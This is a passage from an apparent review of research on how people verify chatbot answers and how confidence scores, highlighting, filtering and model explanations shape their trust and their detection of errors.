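For the survey, Warren and colleagues used an online panel matched to the US adult population and kept only people who used a chatbot at least monthly. They asked how important it would be to know when the chatbot was not confident. The share who called it important depended on the topic:

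| Topic | Important to know |
|---|---|
| Health or medical advice | 79% |
| Legal matters | 77% |
| Financial planning | 72% |
| Everyday information | 59% |
| Role-playing and games | 42% |

People can easily call a feature important when the question mentions no drawback, such as a screen full of numbers. In the survey's questions about what people do, asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common of seven ways to check an answer. The most common were searching online, reading the sources the chatbot gave and seeing what other people had written about the topic.

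These answers don't necessarily conflict. People may want a score but not think to request one, or may doubt a number that the chatbot gives when asked. Such doubt would be reasonable, because stated confidence performed unevenly in benchmark tests.

### A small effect on first impressions

In the experiment, each participant studied one screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot had been asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

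Below the answer, some participants saw a confidence label, a percentage or a more prominent bubble containing the label. Others saw icons for sources, with or without a sentence expressing confidence, and a control group saw only the answer. Everyone then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Among those who saw some sign of confidence, the average ratings were:

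| What people saw | Rated accuracy |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |
| Right answer | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |
| Gardening | 3.73 |
| Physics | 3.75 |
| Medicine | 3.60 |

Showing high instead of low confidence raised the rating by 0.15 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same amount, which mostly reflects how hard the errors were to spot rather than a strong effect of the scores. Even people who saw low confidence rated the answer well above the middle of the scale.

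Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the type of indicator no longer reliably affected trust, but the answer's correctness had a very large effect. This is a weak argument against confidence scores, because people need a score only when they don't yet know whether the answer is right. A wrong score may still do lasting harm. Trust fell further among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence, perhaps partly because the high-confidence group had trusted the chatbot more to begin with.

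Percentages, which most interviewees had preferred, led to slightly less initial trust than plain labels. It's hard to say whether that is good or bad, because the experiment paired both high and low confidence scores with both right and wrong answers, so the scores didn't help participants tell which answers to trust. The experiment could test whether a score changes people's opinions, but not whether an accurate score makes those opinions more accurate.

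Participants were more sceptical of the medical answers than of the others, whichever confidence indicator they saw. Warren and colleagues suggest that the indicators were also less effective for medicine, but they found no reliable evidence in their tests that the effect of high or low confidence depended on the topic. The scepticism might have come from the test material, since there was only one medical question and its answer ended with advice to consult a professional. The standard gardening and physics answers had no such warning.

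Participants also had nothing at stake, because they didn't have to choose a dose. They couldn't open a source, and no one saw a confidence label on the dose itself, which could have been more useful than one on the whole answer.

### Why surveys disagree about checking

In Warren and colleagues' survey, 94.7% of people said they verified answers some of the time. Yet Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that most employees admit they don't fact-check AI's results before using them at work. That story was based on *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG.

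Gillespie and colleagues asked employees who use AI how often they had relied on its output at work without evaluating the information. The answers were 34% "never", 24% "rarely" and 42% "sometimes" or more often. The widely quoted figure of 66% combines the last two groups. Melbourne Business School's press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, gives the 66% without mentioning that over a third of those people had answered "rarely".

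In the same survey, 56% of employees said they verify most of the time or always that AI output is accurate before using it, 40% said rarely or sometimes, and 4% said never. A lawyer who checks 19 out of 20 memos would belong to both the 66% who have relied on unevaluated output and the 56% who usually verify it. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), but also more likely to say they regularly evaluate output critically (53% against 40%).

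Warren and colleagues' figure of 94.7% is just as broad. It leaves out only the 39 people who never verified and the 14 who always did. The questionnaire asked separately about seven ways of checking, one of which was discussing the topic with a friend, colleague or family member. Someone who only rarely did that, and never checked in any other way, would probably count as verifying some of the time.

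EY (2025), another consulting firm, surveyed 15,060 people in 15 countries and reported that fewer than a third of users check what AI produces. But the statement in its German slides translates as "I have to check AI results to ensure their accuracy and reliability", and 31% agreed. That measures whether people feel obliged to check, which can differ from whether they do. In the United States the figure was 24%, although nearly all of the regular users in Warren and colleagues' US survey reported some checking. Since both figures are for the United States, the wording and the choice of regular users probably explain the gap.

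Other surveys are hard to compare because they measure different things. Microsoft reported in 2025 that 60% of employees were confident enough in AI output not to need to check it, which describes their attitude rather than what they did. Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap*, from a company that sells résumé services, asked US workers how often they review output before using it. According to Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, workers used 66% of AI outputs as produced or with only minor revisions. This doesn't show how many outputs they checked, because someone can check a memo carefully and find nothing to change.

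In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, mostly open-ended questions online. Of those who used language models, 38% said they always verify the output, half said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do.

| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | How often people use seven ways of checking | 94.7% verify some of the time |
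| Gillespie and colleagues | Whether employees had ever relied on unevaluated output | 66% had |
| Gillespie and colleagues | How often employees verify before use | 56% usually or always |
| Ryser and colleagues | Whether people verify output | 38% always, 51% selectively |
| EY | Whether people have to check | 31% agreed |
| Microsoft | Whether employees feel confident enough not to check | 60% did |
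| Resume Now | How often workers review output before use | 35% rarely or only occasionally |

In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 38% of respondents claimed to always verify, compared with 1.4% in Warren and colleagues' survey. Ryser and colleagues' methods may help explain the difference. They recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and about a quarter of their respondents were students. They also showed people an example of a hallucination, and some respondents seem to have lost trust while filling in the survey.

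None of these surveys focused on lawyers or clinicians. Gillespie and colleagues compared industries, including health care, and found no differences in complacent or inappropriate use after adjusting for how often people used AI. That measure covers many habits besides failing to check, such as uploading company data to public tools, so it is weak evidence of how carefully clinicians verify a dose.

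The surveys suggest that most people who use AI check some of its output and few check all of it. People also say that the stakes influence what they check, as the decision rule recommends. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents trusted ChatGPT "100%" when a mistake would be acceptable and 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Higher stakes are a reason to check more, but they don't make an answer less likely to be true. This respondent seems to have combined stakes and likelihood in one number, and might interpret a displayed confidence score the same way.

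### Watching people check

People who say they always verify may not always do so. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, some who said this also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically. Gillespie and colleagues warn that employees may understate careless use, even when answering anonymously, because they want to look responsible. The same motive would lead them to overstate how often they verify.

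Observation avoids some of this. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for half an hour each on tasks the participants had already planned to do. The participants thought aloud while the observers recorded their screens. To keep the behaviour natural, the observers did not tell them beforehand that they were interested in how people check chatbot answers.

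Participants often checked an answer when it clashed with something they already knew, made a bold statement without a reference, or didn't sound like the paper it was summarising. These triggers work best for people who know the subject. Researchers new to a topic often didn't check at all, though some were more careful because they were new to it. A good confidence score could therefore be most useful to a patient or a junior lawyer, who has less knowledge to help them recognise a false claim.

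Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own work, which Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out may never happen. Six also noticed errors and accepted the answer anyway. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of a model, GPT-4 instead of GPT-4v, and decided that it made no difference. That may have been a sensible judgement about how much the error mattered, though in a survey it could look like a failure to verify.

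Another participant, who had received inaccurate quotations before, checked one quotation against the paper and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The participant was satisfied and did not check the other three quotations. This one successful check raised the participant's trust in the others, although it gave little evidence that they were accurate. A separate confidence score for each quotation might discourage this, because a low score would still appear beside an unchecked quotation, but the study did not test such scores.

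Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed people closely, but note that they missed most quick decisions not to check a claim because people voiced only the more deliberate ones. Surveys will also miss these decisions if people don't notice making them.

Checking can also fail. One participant opened a link to a paper that a research tool had wrongly labelled a systematic review, believed the label and discarded the paper. That person could truthfully report having looked at the source. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) therefore separates doubting an answer, trying to check it, checking it successfully and relying on it. Of the 18 studies it compares, only six examined checking and two examined doubt, while nearly all measured reliance. It recommends recording behaviour directly, such as which sources people open and which answers they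 revise. Some experiments with marked answers do this.

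## Experiments in which users see doubt marked inside an answer

Since 2023, researchers have put colours, scores and warnings inside model answers and recorded what people then opened, searched for and decided. The marks often change behaviour. They can draw people's attention to errors, particularly when people have to check something anyway, but some displays make people check less. Even when people check the claims more likely to be wrong, their decisions haven't reliably improved.

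### Coloured numbers in 2023

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested colour marks on individual numbers in an answer. They asked 120 online workers to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length, using a search tool that ran on GPT-3. One group saw plain answers. A second group saw a measurement in red if the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red marks, plus the more probable measurements in green.

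The first two pairs of cars were easy. For the third pair, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong cargo figure. Only 26% of the people who saw plain answers chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green.

The marks worked by leading people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants who began the third task by asking the tool for the whole comparison at once, 15 of the 31 who saw marks asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw plain answers. In the second task, where the tool was right, the figures were 5 of 24 and 2 of 19.

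The experiment's design favoured the marks, because Spatharioti and colleagues chose a third task in which the model would assign a low probability to its wrong figure, and they gave the tool the true measurements for every later question. A red mark therefore usually indicated a real error, and asking again usually produced the right figure. People evidently respond to a mark on one number when the mark is reliable and they can check it with one question. The scores in benchmark tests are much less reliable, and a lawyer can't check a holding by asking the same tool again.

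### Scores for whole answers, reasoning steps and words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared several levels of detail in one experiment. The 192 participants lived in the United States, most had university degrees, and none worked in medicine. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers GPT-4o mini had written in advance, four of which were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open links in the answer or search the web.

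Villavicencio and colleagues assigned 48 people at random to each of four displays:

- **No scores:** the answer alone.
- **Whole answer:** one percentage for the model's stated uncertainty, shown as a bar.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram that connected the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with a stated score.
- **Words:** red shading that was darker for less probable words, with a slider to hide the fainter marks.

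| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Word shading raised overall agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%, and no other display changed agreement significantly. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so the shading made people more willing to accept an answer but no better at telling whether it was right. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays.

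Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks give "local reassurance". That seems plausible, because most words in fluent text have a high probability even when the statement is false. A wrong answer may therefore have only a few words marked in red, and a reader may take the unmarked words around them as approved.

The diagram of reasoning steps had a different effect. People who saw it clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no scores, and searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2%. They reported relying on the AI more often, though they didn't agree with it more often. They were less confident in their own answers, at 3.96 out of 5 compared with 4.25. They seem to have treated the diagram as a form of checking, much as one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took a high score to mean the system had already verified the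 answer.

People who saw the diagram searched on 33.9% of the questions the model got wrong but only 15.7% of those it got right. The rate for wrong answers is close to the overall rate among people who saw no scores, so most of the drop in searching seems to have come on questions the model got right, where a search was least needed. Good confidence scores ought to have this effect, but accuracy did not improve, perhaps because searching often failed to settle these questions. One participant reported verifying carefully and being very confident, but got half the questions right.

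The size of the drop in link-clicking is less certain. When Villavicencio and colleagues split the diagram group's clicks by whether the model was right, the two rates were 11.8% and 20.4%, which can't average to the group's overall rate of 31.8%.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of finer detail. The word shading came from word probabilities, while the other scores were the model's own statements about its uncertainty, and each level of detail had a different kind of display. A diagram of arguments organises the answer as well as showing scores, so it might reduce clicking even without any numbers. Villavicencio and colleagues defend the differences as realistic because each level of detail normally has its own method. They also chose not to select answers for the quality of their scores, so the displays sometimes showed little doubt about wrong answers, and users might have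 behaved differently with better scores.

The rise in agreement could also be due to chance. The study compared each of three displays with showing no scores, on ten outcomes. If the displays had no effect, one or two of those 30 tests would still be expected to reach the 5% level. Six did, so the displays probably had some effect.

Most importantly for claim-level confidence, none of the displays scored individual factual claims. The diagram came closest, but a single argument in it can contain several claims or an inference between them. Participants also answered each question with a single yes or no, so they never had to separate the true claims in an answer from the false ones.

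### Highlighted words with nothing to consult

Word highlighting had nearly the opposite effect in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), an experiment with 400 online participants. Each person answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice was wrong. Some people saw the advice alone, while others saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify the information, with improbable words highlighted in red or pink, or in a version that argued for an answer without naming it.

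The results below cover only cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer:

| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Improbable words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting helped people resist bad advice. They also seemed to follow good advice less often, though that drop was not statistically significant. If good and bad advice were equally common, people would have made the right choice 55% of the time with plain advice, 57% with highlighting, and about 64% with the disclaimer. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of following good advice to following bad.

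A one-line disclaimer did better than marks on particular words, which counts against the expectation that finer signals help. But the disclaimer did not have this advantage in a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

Their participants could not verify anything, because the instructions told them not to consult outside sources, and they had already committed to an answer. A mark of doubt could therefore only push them back towards that answer, whereas Villavicencio and colleagues' participants had none to return to. In both experiments, the highlighting mainly changed how willing people were to accept the model's output and did little to help them choose when to accept it.

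### Five checks to spend

In *U-Lens* (July 2026), Mei, Liu and colleagues looked more directly at whether people check the right things. They asked 18 people aged 18 to 26 to review long answers before passing them to a teammate. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, wrote the answers, which were biographies and explanations of events or scientific ideas. Each person had to make exactly five checks per answer. A check could mean opening a Wikipedia page, asking a model, judging the item from memory or recording that it was still in doubt.

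Each participant reviewed one answer with each of two displays. The simpler display labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other display, U-Lens, which Mei and colleagues built, marked passages of different sizes, from single words to relations between sentences, and ranked them in a list. Selecting a passage opened a card that explained what might be wrong and suggested how to check it. Both displays used the same trained formula to turn word probabilities into scores, except that U-Lens scored relations separately.

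| Outcome | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text without an error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
| Quality of the note to the teammate, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Judgments that were correct | 62.5% | 72.5% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgments. Participants found the sentence labels hard to act on because the labels often marked too many sentences, leaving people to decide where to start. Thirteen of the 18 participants said U-Lens had pointed out factual details, such as a birthplace, that they would normally have assumed were right. Participants chose the recommended way of checking in fewer than half of cases (43 of 90).

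The sample was small, and two of the 18 people may be missing from these results. An average of 1.75 wasted checks is impossible for 18 people, because the total would be 31.5, but it is possible for 16. Mei and colleagues also tested their own system, on answers they had selected to contain a moderate number of errors. In an answer with only one error, at least four of the five compulsory checks would have to be on correct text.

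Counting those checks as wasted makes sense when a reviewer can make only five, but a lawyer would find it useful to confirm that a quotation is genuine. The experiment also measured which parts of the text people checked, not how many errors remained in the text they passed on.

### Whether to check and what to check

The results from Villavicencio and colleagues and from Mei and colleagues can both be right. People answering the medical questions could skip checking, so a display could reduce how much they checked. But people using U-Lens had to make five checks, so the display could change only what they checked.

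Another difference is that Villavicencio and colleagues compared scores with plain answers, while Mei and colleagues compared ranked, explained marks with sentence labels. U-Lens may therefore show doubt better than sentence labels do, yet be no better than plain text for someone who is free to stop reading. It also gave people a specific possible error to look for, such as a confusion between two places, which a percentage beside an argument doesn't do.

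The two tasks also differed. Claim-level confidence is meant to help people find errors scattered through a long answer, which a yes-or-no medical question barely involves. Mei and colleagues also trained their scoring formula on the same kinds of text that participants later reviewed, whereas the medical scores involved little or no such training.

A lawyer who must verify every authority before filing is more like the people using U-Lens, because the lawyer will do the checks anyway and can use the marks to decide what to check first. A patient reading about a drug at home is more like the people answering medical questions, and a reassuring display could lead the patient to skip the only check they might have made.

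Neither experiment showed that people reliably make better decisions when their attention is better directed. With U-Lens, about 97% of people's checks were of text that contained an error, but only 72.5% of their judgments were correct. In roughly a quarter of the checks, therefore, people looked at a real error and did not recognise it.

If the lawyer's check on the holding in the *Marlow* memo were right only 72.5% of the time, it would be worth about 0.3 when the penalty for a false claim is 20, compared with 2.75 for a perfect check. But a lawyer reading a court opinion should be more accurate than students checking unfamiliar biographies.

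### What happens to unmarked text

Marks may also change how people read the rest of an answer. One of Mei and colleagues' participants admitted to not reading unmarked content very carefully. Another said that if an error appeared in a sentence U-Lens hadn't marked, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Six of the 18 participants worried that moving from mark to mark interrupted their reading or made it harder to understand the answer as a whole.

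One participant, by contrast, said that when not in a hurry, they would look harder for problems outside the marked passages. That avoids neglecting the unmarked text but gives up some of the time the marks save. These comments come from interviews, so they can't show how many errors people missed because of the marks. An experiment could measure this by planting errors in unmarked text and comparing how often people find them with and without marks elsewhere.

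The harm depends on how the person would have read the answer without marks. Suppose an answer has 100 claims, five of them false, and the marks perform as well as Obeso and colleagues' best probe, which would flag about 13 claims. A reader with time to check only 13 claims would find an average of 0.65 false ones by choosing at random and 3.5 by following the marks. A reader who would have checked all 100 claims without marks, but now checks only the marked ones, would find an average of 3.5 false claims instead of all five.

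Skipping the 87 unmarked claims saves 87 checks and leaves 1.5 false claims in use, so it is still worthwhile if the loss from using a false claim is less than 58 times the effort of a check. For a false dose or an invented quotation in a court filing, the loss could easily be greater. The marks can therefore harm a careful reader of a high-stakes report, even though they can help a busy reader when the stakes are low.

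### Hiding doubtful text

A developer could remove claims that seem false instead of marking them. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested this with 148 IBM employees, who played the role of journalists reading biographies written by ChatGPT. The biographies came from Min and colleagues' 2023 dataset, in which people had labelled every claim. On average, 43% of the claims in the chosen biographies were wrong.

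Each participant saw one of five versions and then judged whether particular statements about the person were correct. Participants had a link to the person's Wikipedia page throughout.

| Version | Trust, out of 5 | Statements judged correctly | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
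| False parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Removing the false parts or making them vague led to more trust and better judgments than highlighting them. A vague version of "moving to Paris in 1950" could be "moving to another country in the 1950s". None of the four altered versions differed significantly from the original text in how well people judged statements, and the differences in how often people opened Wikipedia weren't significant either.

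The extra trust was deserved, because the cleaned-up biographies contained no known errors, while the originals were nearly half wrong. Removing the errors depended on the human labels, which no working product has for a new answer. Bouchard and colleagues found that filtering by real confidence scores leaves some false claims in place. Readers might trust the filtered text more too.

The poor result for highlighting is harder to explain. A third of the judgments in that group were wrong, even though the highlights were accurate and anyone who followed them would have judged almost every statement correctly. Many participants must have missed, misread or ignored the highlights. The designers had chosen orange because people in an earlier interview study associated it with something being wrong, but a reader could also take a coloured background as emphasis.

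Do and Geyer say that their findings do not apply to high-stakes systems where people need to oversee and validate the output. Vague statements are also of little use when readers need the detail, since a doctor can't prescribe "a moderate dose" and a lawyer can't cite "a court in Ohio". As a compromise, Do and Geyer suggest letting readers reveal hidden text by moving the pointer over it. A clinician could then at least see that the system had removed a warning.

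### Trust and preference are not error detection

People often like coloured answers, but that is weak evidence that the colours help them find mistakes. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) showed 208 IBM employees different ways of displaying how well each part of an answer matched a source. Half saw an answer about Beyoncé's films, and the rest saw one about a medical or human resources question. Participants preferred a version that coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green.

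That version also raised trust, from 2.63 to 3.31 out of 7 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. People rated it easier to check than plain text in the first experiment, but the difference in the second was not significant. In the second experiment, people rated answers with a number on every word harder to check than plain text, at 3.57 compared with 4.81. A 35-claim legal memo with a percentage after every claim could have the same problem.

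In both experiments, participants rated their trust in the system and how easy it was to judge the answer's accuracy with the source shown beside it. Neither tested whether people found more errors. Trust rose even though the wording, including the errors, stayed the same. A system that marks its own mistakes may deserve more trust, but that depends on the marks being right. In these experiments, Do and colleagues either wrote the scores by hand or calculated them by comparing the edited answer with a correct version.

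They suggest that the colours may help people reach an appropriate level of trust. Trust rose among people who had first rated the answer as inaccurate and fell among those who had first rated it as accurate. However, unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate something again, so some of this pattern could have appeared without the colours.

In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded both the behaviour and the opinions of 26 creative professionals who developed climate stories with an AI tool that quoted research documents. In one version, coloured underlines showed how closely each quotation matched its source, with green for a strong match, yellow for a partial one and red for a weak one. Clicking a quotation opened the document at the relevant passage.

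Participants moved the pointer over citations 21.4 times on average with the underlines and 3.5 times without them, but the plain version had less to point at because its quotations weren't interactive. Participants opened sources 2.6 times with the underlines and 1.8 times without them, which was not a significant difference. They made significantly more visits of under 30 seconds with the underlines, which may be long enough to compare a quotation with its source. Trust also rose, from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7.

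The underlines drew attention to the right places. Participants who used both kinds pointed at each doubtful quotation 3.2 times on average and at each well-matched one 0.9 times. Xu and colleagues reviewed the 84 quotations marked yellow or red and found that 79 were wrong, including 37 that the model had made up. The marks were this accurate partly because comparing a quotation with a document is much easier than estimating whether a general claim is true.

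In a legal tool, a reader could easily think a green underline beneath a genuine quotation means that the quoted opinion also supports the lawyer's point. Xu and colleagues did not measure how many wrong quotations the writers caught or left in their stories.

### Source passages or a model's explanation

When someone checks a claim, the material they see can matter as much as the mark that prompted the check. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were false. People could consult the full article, three passages from a keyword search, or an explanation written by a language model.

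The explanations were the fastest to use, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The averages hide a large difference in the kinds of mistakes people made. The acceptance rates below follow from each group's overall accuracy and the share of answers it accepted:

| Material | Time per correct judgment | Accuracy | True answers accepted | False answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
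| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

People who read explanations accepted nearly everything, including more than half of the false answers. Because most answers were true, this barely lowered their accuracy. But in the lawyer's example, using a true claim gains 5 and using a false one loses 20. At those values, and ignoring the effort of checking, 100 answers would be worth about 160 to someone with the full article, 180 to someone with the passages and −14 to someone with the explanations.

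The test put explanations at a disadvantage because Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, even the false ones. It sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. But participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. An explanation from a model that looked for evidence for and against the answer might mislead fewer people. Still, a model that defends its own claim when a user questions it would give much the same kind of explanation as in the test.

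Short passages also have limits. When answers combined information from across an article, people given the full article were significantly more accurate than those given explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than those given passages, though that difference could be due to chance. A lawyer may therefore be able to check a quotation from a short passage, but not a holding.

### Clinicians and lawyers

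None of these studies set out to recruit clinicians or lawyers, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded people with medical jobs. They cite a 2025 study by Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan of AI confidence in breast cancer care, but note that earlier work of this kind mostly concerned systems that output a single label, which has no separate claims to mark.

Professionals might respond differently. A pharmacist may recognise a wrong dose without a mark and know where to confirm it, so marks could help less while checks succeed more often. Irons and colleagues expect professional data curators to be less inclined to accept a model's explanation. But a doctor reviewing the thirtieth note of the day has less time than a paid volunteer with eight questions, and more reason to treat unmarked text as safe.
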